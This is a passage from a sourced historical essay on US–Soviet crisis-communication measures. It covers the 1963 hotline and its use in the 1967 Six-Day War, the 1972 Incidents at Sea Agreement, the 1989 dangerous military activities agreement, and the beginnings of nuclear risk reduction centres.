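The American terminal was in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, not in the White House. Its Soviet counterpart was supposed to be in the Kremlin, though Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor as party leader, once told American journalists that it was across Red Square in the Communist Party's headquarters. The United States gave Moscow four teleprinters (typewriters that send and print text over a wire) with Latin letters, and the Soviet Union gave Washington four with Cyrillic letters, made in East Germany. This let each side print the other's messages as they were typed.

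An operator in Washington typed the president's message in English, and a cipher machine encrypted it with a method called one-time tape. The machine treated the text as a string of ones and zeros and compared it, digit by digit, with a random string on a paper tape. It wrote 0 where the two digits matched and 1 where they differed, so the text 1011 and the tape 0110 gave 1101. In Moscow, a machine with an identical tape applied the same rule to turn 1101 back into 1011. Operators destroyed the tapes after use. An eavesdropper without the tape could learn only the length of the message, because for any text of that length, some tape would have produced the same signal. Each country made the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered the other side's copies through its embassy.

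The encryption machine also made the hotline politically easier to accept. It was a Norwegian model that anyone could buy for about $1,000, so neither government had to reveal its own secret methods to the other.

The encrypted text went by cable from Washington under the Atlantic to London, then through Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup, and operators had to be able to switch to it quickly. They needed the backup because a Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

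Messages from Moscow arrived in Russian, and the Americans translated them themselves, because a translator working into his own language is more likely to catch the sender's tone. An officer called the Presidential Translator first read each message at sight and decided whether to telephone the president with an oral translation. A rough written translation followed, and then a final one prepared with the State Department. When a real message came in, the staff locked the doors and took orders directly from the president.

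Short messages could now be sent within minutes. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's first message to Moscow left at 8:57 a.m. and arrived at 8:59, according to the archival note on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* shows that a later one took seven minutes. Translation could take much longer. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints a Soviet message headed 9:48 a.m. on 8 June, with a sight translation marked 10:28. Long messages would also have been slow to send. At 66 words a minute, the teletype would have needed about 45 minutes to send Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, which was about 3,000 words long.

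Operators tested the line around the clock, Washington on even hours and Moscow on odd hours. They sent poems, short stories and passages about nature or music, and avoided politics. The first American test message, on 30 August 1963, was the typing-drill sentence about the quick brown fox. Moscow replied with a description of the setting sun, which the American operators could not read, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013).

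The planners preferred text to voice mainly because a leader on the telephone has to respond immediately, through an interpreter who is also rushed. A written message gives him time to consult advisers and leaves both sides with an exact record. In addition, engineers in 1963 could hardly encrypt speech well enough for two heads of government, and the better methods developed later were national secrets that neither side would share.

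| Agreed | Change | In service |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Teletype by cable, with radio as backup | August 1963 |
| 1971 | Two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat and one through the Soviet Molniya system; radio dropped, cable kept as backup | January 1978 |
| 1984 | Fax, for maps, charts and handwritten letters | 1986; teletype switched off in 1988 |
| 2007–08 | Computer network, with email for leaders' messages and chat for the operators | January 2008 |

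The 1971 agreement came out of the SALT negotiations on strategic weapons, where both delegations worried that the original link might fail in the emergencies it was meant for. Schelling had hoped that leaders could use such a line to stop a nuclear war after it had begun. Satellites made the hotline harder to cut, but perhaps not hard enough for that purpose. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the system could not survive a nuclear exchange between the two countries.

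### The June 1967 war

Israel went to war with Egypt on the morning of 5 June 1967, and Syria and Jordan soon joined the fighting. The United States supported Israel, and the Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria. At 7:59 a.m. Washington time, a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, arrived on the hotline. The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts it as the first substantive message since the link opened, though the Arms Control Association lists an earlier American use, on the day of Kennedy's assassination. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learned only then that the line ended at the Pentagon, and ordered a connection to the White House.

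The Six-Day War is the only case in which historians can readily read the whole hotline exchange. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, counted 19 messages between Kosygin and Johnson in six days, plus one retransmitted telegram between their foreign ministers, for the official total of 20. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 in English. Kosygin started every exchange except one.

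Neither leader had used the link in the weeks before the war, when it might have helped most. Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping on 23 May, which Israel regarded as an act of war. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged letters about the danger on 27 and 28 May, but they sent them through ordinary diplomatic channels. Kosygin did not answer Johnson's last letter.

In his first hotline message, Kosygin declared that the great powers had a duty to end the fighting and urged Johnson to "exert appropriate influence" on Israel. In their 2017 article, Simon and Simon suspect that the message was a diversion. It was vague, everything in it could have waited a few hours, and it mentioned only Egypt and Israel although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the machine before the war and said that it might soon be needed. They suggest that the Politburo had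 the text ready and was buying time for its allies. In their 2020 article, however, they treat the message as the moment when Kosygin dropped the accusations in his May letter and began to address Johnson as a partner. They also cite evidence that he and his colleagues approached the machine with "burning urgency". The text is compatible with either reading, and no Soviet document has settled whether Kosygin meant to clarify or mislead.

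The exchange of 6 June partly cleared up a false accusation. Johnson complained that Soviet newspapers were accusing the United States of taking part in the Israeli attack, and told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships' crews in the Mediterranean, who reported that no American aircraft had taken part, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result. The Americans kept rebutting the story for days, and on 7 June Johnson was still complaining that it had led to mob attacks on American embassies.

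Other delays that day had nothing to do with the hotline. The Politburo had settled the contents of Kosygin's message during the night but did not send it for about ten hours. Meanwhile the two countries' ambassadors were negotiating a ceasefire at the United Nations, and the Soviet ambassador lacked up-to-date orders. Eventually a Soviet deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. The Americans heard in New York that Moscow had accepted the ceasefire 45 minutes before Kosygin told Johnson over the hotline.

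The clearest success came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Johnson was sending forces to the scene, which the Soviet navy might have taken for American entry into the war. He used the hotline to tell Kosygin what had happened and that the forces' "sole purpose" was to investigate. Kosygin, who learned of the attack from this message, passed the assurance to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so. The Americans also sent the news through the embassies, so the hotline may have saved only an hour or two, but that could matter while the Soviet navy was watching American movements towards a war zone.

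Two days later, Israeli forces were still advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire. After the Soviet leadership had argued fiercely about how to respond, Kosygin used the link to warn that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take whatever action was necessary, "including military", and that this could bring the superpowers into "a clash, which may lead to a grave catastrophe". Six messages followed in little more than three hours. Johnson made no threat in return, and wrote that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and was about to stop. Kosygin objected that this information "is not borne out" by events, and at that point he was right. Johnson may have been misinformed, or may have been presenting Israeli promises as facts. Miller observes that neither would have built much confidence.

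At the same time, Johnson ordered the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast to show resolve, according to McNamara. The crisis ended that day, partly because Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Simon and Simon mainly credit the calm of the American reply. Moscow delivered the ultimatum over the hotline, which also let Johnson answer before the deadline.

Because the exchange was so fast, the leaders risked making decisions before useful intelligence reached them. A KGB officer in Washington had orders to sound out an American official over lunch about how the United States would react if the Soviets intervened. By the time they ate, the leaders had finished the dangerous part of the exchange. If it had gone badly, Kosygin would have had to decide whether to intervene without the one report that might have warned him off.

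### Later uses

Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War, but no government has published an official list, and unofficial lists differ. For most episodes, historians have only a sentence in a memoir, not the text of the messages.

In December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, President Richard Nixon's government used the hotline to press the Soviet Union over its support for India. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and an aide had drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". By his account, the message was meant to coerce and had little to do with clearing up a misunderstanding.

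Nixon used the link again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Simon and Simon count that war as a crisis the superpowers managed through cooperation, but a successful outcome does not show what the hotline contributed. The surviving summaries do not include the number or wording of the messages, so classifying them as clarifying, threatening or misleading would be a guess.

After Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency. He presumably made American anger clear, but the invasion had already begun, and nobody has shown that the message changed Soviet policy. Carter had also used the hotline in March 1977 to try to advance arms talks. Soviet officials considered at least one of his messages an improper use of an emergency channel. This was odd, because after the 1967 war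 Kosygin had turned down a proposal for yearly summits on the ground that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

Most of these episodes concern wars or invasions in other countries, not the accidents that the White House had stressed in 1963. On 9 November 1979 American warning systems falsely showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack, and apparently neither side used the hotline. Nor did they use it during the Able Archer exercise of 1983. American officials did not know how alarmed some Soviet commanders were, so they had no reason to send a reassuring message. A hotline can correct a misreading only after someone suspects one, so leaders who don't realise that they disagree about the danger may not use it when it would help.

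### The 1964 criticism and the evidence of benefit

In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party charged that the administration had alienated proven allies by opening a hotline with a sworn enemy before opening one with a friend. It also described the decision as part of a course that it compared to Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938.

The comparison with Munich is weak. The Soviet Union gained no territory, weapons or secrets from the hotline, and the United States kept every means of deterrence it had. Opening the line to Moscow first also made sense, because the missile crisis had exposed a dangerous delay between Washington and Moscow, not between Washington and London, and a government needs an emergency line more to a country it might fight by mistake than to an ally.

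The complaint that the hotline could sideline allies is stronger. Britain tried to become a third partner in the agreement, according to Egilsson's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2003), and both France and Britain had their own lines to Moscow by 1967. Simon and Simon point out that allies may not be consulted when two superpowers can settle things in minutes. On 10 June 1967, Kosygin and Johnson discussed what Israel and Syria would do next without either country taking part.

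It is harder to establish whether the hotline made war less likely. Johnson told Kosygin two weeks after the 1967 war that it had helped them "to alleviate the situation", but he was being polite to a guest. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, the link "proved its worth" by preventing misunderstanding of American fleet movements. The *Liberty* messages are the best evidence for this in the record.

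Simon and Simon (2020) offer a more ambitious explanation. By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. They argue that its main value is symbolic, because a leader who uses it acts as if he trusted his rival and invites the rival to do the same. They expect this to work only if both leaders think they are in a crisis, the messages stay private, and the leaders do not already trust each other personally. The theory would explain why Kosygin took Johnson's complaint about the Soviet press seriously on the hotline after ignoring it elsewhere.

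But the threats of 1967 and 1971 fit the theory badly, and in 2017 the same authors had concluded that Moscow gave the hotline no special significance. Their evidence also comes from two crises that ended well. They acknowledge this limitation but argue that such evidence is suitable for early research. Egilsson is more sceptical about hotlines in general and argues that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued them for prestige rather than for use in a crisis.

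The record is too thin to choose firmly between these views. Nobody can know how June 1967 would have gone without the hotline, and the superpowers never again confronted each other as directly as they had over Cuba, so it was never used in the kind of crisis it was built for. Soviet records of how the Politburo interpreted American messages may not exist, or may be unreliable because Soviet leaders sometimes wrote documents with posterity in mind. The evidence supports a modest claim that, at least once, the hotline quickly delivered an explanation that a worried rival leader believed and acted on, even though he still held the Americans partly responsible for the war.

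### Present status

American and Russian presidents now mostly talk by telephone over the Direct Voice Link, which dates from a 1990 agreement. Officials usually schedule calls in advance so that interpreters can be present. The link shares the hotline's satellite connection but is not part of the hotline, though public statements often fail to distinguish the two. Early in the war in Ukraine, the two countries also set up a dedicated de-escalation line, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022).

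In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that a Moscow–Washington link was not in use, but news reports differ on which one. *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (The Star, 2024) reports that he answered "No" when asked whether the old hotline was still active, and added that the presidents have a newer protected channel with video. In the South China Morning Post's account, the "No" refers to the newer channel, which existed but was not in use.

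Peskov was more positive in March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. He said a hotline between the presidents was still in place and complained that Joe Biden's administration had hardly used it, according to TASS's *Hotline between Moscow and Washington remains in place* (2025). In June 2026 he said that calls between Vladimir Putin and Trump "can be organized quite rapidly", though none was planned, according to Interfax's *Putin-Trump phone call not on agenda for now* (2026). The two presidents can evidently reach each other, but none of these remarks establishes whether operators in Moscow and the Pentagon still staff and test the text link that grew out of the 1963 memorandum.

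## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1967, less than four weeks before Kosygin sent his first message over the hotline, an American destroyer collided with two Soviet destroyers on consecutive days. The two governments did not use the hotline to discuss the collisions. Each protested to the other's diplomats, and the commander of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, used a Moscow newspaper to accuse the American captain of malice. Five years later Gorshkov signed an agreement with the Americans that set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other and let the two navies deal with violations themselves.

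### Shouldering in the Sea of Japan

Until about 1960, most dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces took place in the air, where American planes gathered intelligence along and sometimes inside the Soviet border. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, cite an estimate that the United States lost more than 200 airmen this way. The encounters shifted to the sea as the Soviet navy grew and began to operate far from home. In a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), the historian David Winkler describes Soviet crews aiming weapons at American carrier groups, firing flares and blinding them with searchlights. The Soviets complained too, especially about American jets that flew low over their cargo ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who commanded the US Navy when the agreement was signed, called these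 encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He had taken part himself in 1962 as captain of a destroyer in the Baltic.

A carrier has to hold a steady course while its aircraft take off and land, so a ship that cuts across its path can stop flight operations. The usual defence was shouldering, in which an escort moved between the carrier and the intruder and stayed there, so that the intruder had to turn away or risk hitting it.

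On the morning of 10 May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* was screening the carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan. One observer counted fourteen times that a Soviet destroyer came within 100 yards, including two when it came within 50 feet. Shortly after eleven, the two ships scraped along each other for about a minute. The next afternoon the *Walker* collided with another Soviet destroyer, which left a small hole in each ship above the waterline. Nobody appeared to be hurt, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016).

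The two navies disagreed about almost everything else. The Americans said the first Soviet ship kept closing in on the *Walker*'s side and the second suddenly turned across its bow, while the Soviets said the *Walker* ran into both. Gorshkov told the newspaper *Izvestia* that two such collisions in clear weather could only be deliberate, and that the Americans had lowered their fenders beforehand. The *Walker*'s captain was just as suspicious. Within two minutes of the second collision, the Soviet ship signalled that he had broken the rules of the road, and he thought its crew must have written the message in advance.

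The two sides' histories disagree about which Soviet ship was involved in the first day's collision. American accounts name the *Besslednyi*, but Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, argue that it was the *Veskii*, whose former captain described the collision in a Vladivostok newspaper in 2005. The larger disagreement was about why the ships were there. American officials complained of harassment on the high seas, while *Pravda* called the exercise itself a provocative military demonstration near the Soviet coast.

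Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested letting American captains use their weapons. Gorshkov ridiculed him, remarking that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided. President Johnson's administration also wanted to avoid that and decided to propose talks.

### Why the Soviet navy accepted

Winkler dates the American proposal for talks on "Safety on the Sea" to 16 April 1968, while FAS puts it in March. The Soviet government ignored it for more than two years, even though a Soviet bomber crashed near the carrier *Essex* that May, killing the bomber's whole crew. On 10 November 1970, a Soviet foreign ministry official, Georgi Korniyenko, told the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow that "competent organs" were ready to meet.

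The timing has invited speculation. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had crossed in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean to disrupt its flying. The carrier hit it, and two Soviet sailors died. Winkler doubts that any bureaucracy reacts overnight. He gives more weight to the detention of an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia in a storm. The Soviets had held him and his companions for almost three weeks and were about to release them. They may also have wanted to make a friendly gesture towards the American military. But Winkler thinks this explains only the date.

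He offers several motives for the Soviet decision to invite the Americans. The Soviet navy had expanded so fast that officers in their early thirties were commanding modern missile ships. During the first round of talks, a senior Soviet captain admitted to an American delegate that some of these men might lack the necessary maturity and ship-handling skill, and that this was one reason for the invitation. The delegate recalled the conversation two decades later, so the wording is approximate. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown, from a capacity of about four million tons in 1958 to more than thirteen million, and Western navies could easily harass it. The navy also ranked low among the Soviet armed services. If it became the only one with a regular relationship with its American counterpart, it would gain standing at home, and the Americans would have to treat it as an equal.

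Redden and Saunders put more weight on both sides' fear of escalation. An incident in the air usually involved a few planes whose pilots were under the direct control of officers on the ground, but a collision at sea could draw in any large groups of ships nearby before anyone ashore understood what was happening. The Soviet exercise Okean 70, which involved more than 200 vessels in several oceans, made this easy to picture. Soviet intelligence ships now also worked off the American coasts, where they were as exposed to harassment as American ones were near the Soviet Union. Redden and Saunders consider fear of escalation the most likely main motive but admit that there is too little evidence to rank the motives precisely.

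Even a Soviet admiral who thought a war at sea very unlikely had reason to want the agreement, because of the prestige it might bring. The Americans could instead expect fewer interruptions to flights from their carriers.

Naval officers ran the talks, which took two nine-day sessions, one in Moscow in October 1971 and one in Washington in May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical subject and to the navies' success in keeping the talks away from political attention. When the American delegation landed in Moscow, its hosts promised that it would not face the usual obstructions because the talks were the navy's affair. Gorshkov and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement on 25 May 1972 at the Moscow summit, where the treaties on nuclear weapons overshadowed it.

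### Fixed distances and submarines

The main dispute was over the Soviet delegation's proposal to fix minimum distances that ships and aircraft must keep from each other. The Americans refused, partly because the rule would have limited their intelligence gathering more than the Soviets'. American warships made hundreds of port calls abroad at which visitors could come aboard, whereas Soviet ships were much harder to see. Governments were also negotiating over the law of the sea at the time, and the Americans feared that fixed distances would set a dangerous precedent, presumably because a warship with a protected zone around it controls a patch of open ocean.

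The Soviet side dropped its proposal on the understanding that the navies could return to it, and raised it again at the yearly reviews. American participants later told Winkler that the proposal had probably been harmless and meant to address a real worry. They had been suspicious of it in 1972, but the two sides could still reach an agreement by leaving it out.

Whether the agreement should set fixed distances is still disputed. In 2016 Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, complained that it specified none. A 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute gave some support to this complaint, at least for aircraft. American commanders have a duty to defend themselves against demonstrated hostile intent, and when an attack aircraft passes 200 yards away at more than 500 knots, they have to guess whether it shows such intent. A fixed distance might remove the need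 to guess. Crews can also measure distances much more easily than they could in 1972, and modern sensors have reduced the need to get close to a ship to study it.

With a fixed distance, however, a pilot who stays just outside the limit can claim to have behaved correctly, no matter how threatening his approach was. Under a general rule he has to justify what he did, but the two sides then need somewhere to argue about it. The negotiators left out fixed distances, which made the yearly review much more important.

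Submerged submarines were the other large omission. The agreement mentions them only to require that ships exercising with them show the proper warning signals. It does not limit how a submerged submarine may follow a ship or another submarine. Rules that rely on lights, flags and lookouts are hard to apply to vessels that depend on staying hidden, and revealing where its submarines were would have seriously harmed either navy. The agreement required little sacrifice partly because it covered ships that each side could already see.

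### The articles, the signals and the 1973 protocol

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) goes through most of the 1972 agreement's articles. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposes a similar agreement with China. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) quotes some of the 1972 agreement's wording, and FAS describes the procedures.

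| Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|
| General conduct | Follow the letter and spirit of the international rules for avoiding collisions |
| Ships close together | Stay well clear; do not hinder the movements of the other side's formations; do not manoeuvre in formation in marked lanes with heavy traffic |
| Surveillance | Keep far enough away to avoid the risk of collision; do not embarrass or endanger the ship under observation |
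| Harassment | Do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes; do not launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges |
| Flying and resupply at sea | Keep clear of ships that are launching or recovering aircraft or taking on supplies |
| Aircraft | Approach the other side's ships and aircraft with the greatest caution; no simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships or dropping of dangerous objects near them |
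| Dangerous operations | Warn ships and aircraft in advance, as a rule three to five days ahead |
| Incidents | Exchange information through the naval attachés in the two capitals |
| Review | Meet every year |

Nearly all of these duties concern things that a lookout can see or a camera can record. The ban on simulated attacks comes closest to depending on intention, since a gun crew might be drilling, bluffing or preparing to fire. But the agreement names the physical act, so a captain who points his guns at a passing ship breaks the rule whatever he intends.

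The agreement also required ships in sight of each other to signal what they were doing. The navies used short code groups whose meanings each crew could look up in its own language. FAS gives examples from a 2008 US Navy instruction: "UY2" means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises, "TX2" that it is monitoring pollution, and "ZL3" that it has received a signal but not understood it. A captain who saw missile launchers moving on a Soviet ship could now receive an explanation in seconds, though he still had to decide whether to believe it.

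The two sides held the first yearly review in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his team not to brag or look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. The meeting produced a protocol, signed on 22 May, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. This met part of the old Soviet complaint about American jets and cargo ships, but the protocol did not extend every rule in the agreement to merchant vessels.

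### A violation and what followed

On 1 September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, near Sakhalin. Soviet naval vessels then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, the United States protested through the naval attachés, as the agreement prescribed. Admiral Sylvester Foley, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets did. At the next yearly review, in May 1984, the Soviet delegation discussed its ships' conduct openly, and Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth remembered it doing everything possible to restore confidence.

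This happened in the same months as the Able Archer exercise, when the two governments' views of each other were about as negative as they ever became. The navies only had to address whether Soviet ships had obstructed other ships on the high seas. They did not have to agree on why the Soviet Union had shot down the airliner or what the plane had been doing in Soviet airspace. This account rests on the memories of American admirals. No Soviet account of the decision to stop is available, and the Soviet government may also have had other reasons.

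Both navies changed their practices in response to complaints, and neither had to concede that it had meant any harm. After the 1983 review, the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that whenever a kind of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed their procedures after the Soviets objected to the way American aircraft came alongside Soviet bombers during exercises.

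The review nearly lapsed in 1980. In April, a few months after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan, the American landing ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed, and the US Navy's chief considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that Moscow could then claim the Americans had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress for such violations. Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that Cifrino won the argument and the delegation went to Moscow. It turned down the usual lavish entertainment outside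 the capital. The Soviet officers were offended and repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

This described the reviews well, though it was absurd as an argument about Soviet policy. The admirals compared reports of what a particular ship had done on a particular day and asked whether its conduct complied with the articles. Unlike the delegates at Geneva in 1958, they did not have to establish what the danger was. An officer could accept that his side's destroyer had come too close while believing that the American carrier should never have been there.

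Privacy helped the Soviet side admit fault in the reviews. In 1967 Gorshkov had made his case in a national newspaper, where he could hardly have conceded that a Soviet captain had made a mistake. Both delegations wanted the meetings to continue, but for different reasons. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American team, said that his side treated the agreement as a technical matter, while the Soviet navy valued it more for the political distinction of dealing directly with the Americans.

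Because of this privacy, outsiders cannot check the results. The admirals who praised the agreement were also responsible for making it work, and the public evidence that it worked is much weaker than their confidence suggests.

### Counting incidents

Pedrozo, citing an article by the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo does not explain what counted as an incident or which year the figure of 100 comes from.

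How far incidents fell after the agreement depends heavily on which earlier year is used for comparison. According to Redden and Saunders, dangerous encounters at sea had already dropped markedly in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, when there was no agreement and Moscow was still refusing to talk. They think American expressions of concern were one of the causes. The number rose again in 1970. Starting from a bad year makes the fall look larger, and some of it might have happened without the agreement, particularly as US-Soviet relations were improving.

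Winkler's 2017 history has the longest count. According to Bogart in *Book Review*, it lists some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since, or about nine a year before the agreement and about seven a year between 1972 and 2016. The list does not measure the same thing as the figure of 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s, because at that rate the total would have passed 250 in less than three years.

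The two halves of the list are also hard to compare. The later half includes encounters with the Chinese navy as well as the Soviet and Russian ones. Once the navies had a procedure for reporting violations, they probably also recorded minor events that nobody would have written down in 1960. Neither half includes how often ships met without trouble. The Soviet navy spent much more time at sea in the 1970s than in the 1950s, so even if the number of incidents had stayed the same, each meeting could have been safer.

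Lehman's assessments are less precise but harder to dismiss. In 1983 he said the agreement had "worked very well", and in 1985 he said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was building up the American fleet to confront the Soviet one, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Moscow. However, he had an interest in praising his own service's work, and he published no figures.

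During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides. Pedrozo finds that no serious incident occurred between them and gives the agreement part of the credit. It is impossible to tell how much it deserves, since captains in a crisis may be careful anyway. Overall, dangerous behaviour probably became less common in the agreement's first decade, and the agreement probably contributed. The evidence does not support Pedrozo's stronger claim that unsafe behaviour all but disappeared for forty years.

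The dispute over fixed distances supports Yuan Zhang's less flattering view, in the Wilson Center summary, that each government put its own strategy first. The Americans rejected a rule that might have made collisions even rarer, because it would have hindered their intelligence work, and both sides excluded their submarines. Surveillance continued under the agreement, but the two sides now used signals and behaved more courteously.

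Zhang is probably right that this did not ease the tension between the two countries. Relations were worse in 1983 than in 1972, although the admirals had met every year. But the agreement could succeed without easing tension, because destroyers that follow each other at a safe distance are less likely to kill sailors or start a war by accident than destroyers that scrape hulls. His argument is a serious objection only for someone who expects such measures to make rivals friendlier.

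### The Black Sea bumping and the 1989 agreement

In 1988, near the Crimean peninsula, Soviet warships deliberately bumped American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters to exercise the right of innocent passage. Under this right, a foreign ship may cross a country's coastal waters as long as it does nothing to threaten that country. The United States maintained that warships had this right without asking permission, but the Soviet Union denied that they had it in those waters.

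The 1972 rules were little help off Crimea. They covered the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about what the Americans were entitled to do closer to shore. More importantly, the rules relied on both captains wanting to avoid contact, and the Soviet captains used contact to enforce a legal claim that the Americans had come to contest. Both sides still wanted to avoid a battle, but a light collision was useful to the Soviets, so this was no longer a simple dilemma of common aversions in Stein's terms.

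The governments settled the point of law by negotiating a joint statement, the Uniform Interpretation of the Rules of International Law Governing Innocent Passage, which set out how both would read the rules. Unusually, they had to agree on the substance of their dispute, though not on whether the American ships had been a threat. They left the question of fixed distances open.

Military leaders meanwhile extended the method of 1972 to other forces. On 12 June 1989 the chief of the Soviet General Staff and the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs signed a further agreement in Moscow, which took effect on 1 January 1990. The text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), covers troops on land as well as ships and aircraft. It deals with four kinds of activity in peacetime:

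- entering the other side's territory by mistake or because of circumstances beyond the crew's control;
- using a laser in a way that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment;
- hampering the other side's forces dangerously in a "Special Caution Area", a region that both have agreed to treat with extra care;
- interfering with the other side's command networks in a way that could cause harm.

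The procedure for lasers shows how the agreement works. If a crew believes the other side is pointing a dangerous laser at it, it radios the other side on an agreed frequency and asks it to stop. The other crew must check whether it is using a laser nearby and switch it off if it could cause harm, but does not have to explain what the laser was for. Annexes list the frequencies and set phrases, down to the level of a single vehicle or aircraft. Defence attachés pass on incident reports, and a Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year to examine compliance.

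The 1989 agreement's section on mistaken entry would have covered the American general who landed in Soviet Armenia in 1970. While he was detained, the Soviet authorities kept American embassy staff from seeing the prisoners. Under the agreement, a crew in his position can contact its defence attaché or consul as soon as possible, and the host country must look after the crew and protect its equipment. The agreement would not have covered the Black Sea bumping, because the American ships had entered Soviet waters on purpose. A separate article leaves each side's rights of navigation, overflight and self-defence untouched, so the generals could agree on how to handle a mistake without reopening the argument about where American forces were allowed to go.

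### The reviews since 2022

Both navies kept up the reviews after the Soviet Union dissolved, with some gaps of several years, but they also kept having dangerous encounters. In 2019 the American cruiser *Chancellorsville* had to put its engines into full reverse to avoid a Russian destroyer that came within 50 to 100 feet, according to the US Navy's account in PBS's *U.S. and Russia blame each other in near collision of warships*. Russia blamed the United States. The delegations met in Washington that July for what the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) called a professional discussion. They cancelled the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and met in Moscow in 2021, according to SpaceWar's *US Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea*.

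That 2021 meeting appears to be the last one on the public record. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the agreement's fiftieth anniversary passed that May without the vodka toasts that had marked the fortieth. Winkler thought at the time that the war could justify withdrawing from some of these agreements, but that the negotiators had written them for periods of such tension. Without announcements, outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure that worked in 1983 still works. The two navies may still be meeting, and their attachés may still be passing on complaints.

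Russia still presents such agreements as useful. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar ones that it had with eleven other countries by 1996, most of them NATO members, and another that it signed with Turkey in 2004. Denmark has no such agreement, and in October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen announced that the Danish government had refused even to discuss one, as Карташов (2026) reports in *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*. The embassy complained that Danish forces had made three dangerous approaches to Russian warships in the Baltic in little more than a year, including one in June in which a helicopter came within ten metres. It also said that a Russian corvette fired two red flares towards a Danish helicopter in mid-September. The embassy's account leaves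 out Denmark's reasons for refusing. A government at odds with Moscow over Ukraine may well see an agreement between the two militaries as a political favour, whatever its effect on the safety of helicopter crews.

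## Risk reduction centres and routine notification

In the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971, signed eight months before the naval agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union committed to reporting several nuclear events to each other. The agreement created no office to send or receive the reports. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up such an office in each capital, and at first the offices handled only the most routine of these reports, advance notice of missile launches.

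### The Accidents Measures Agreement

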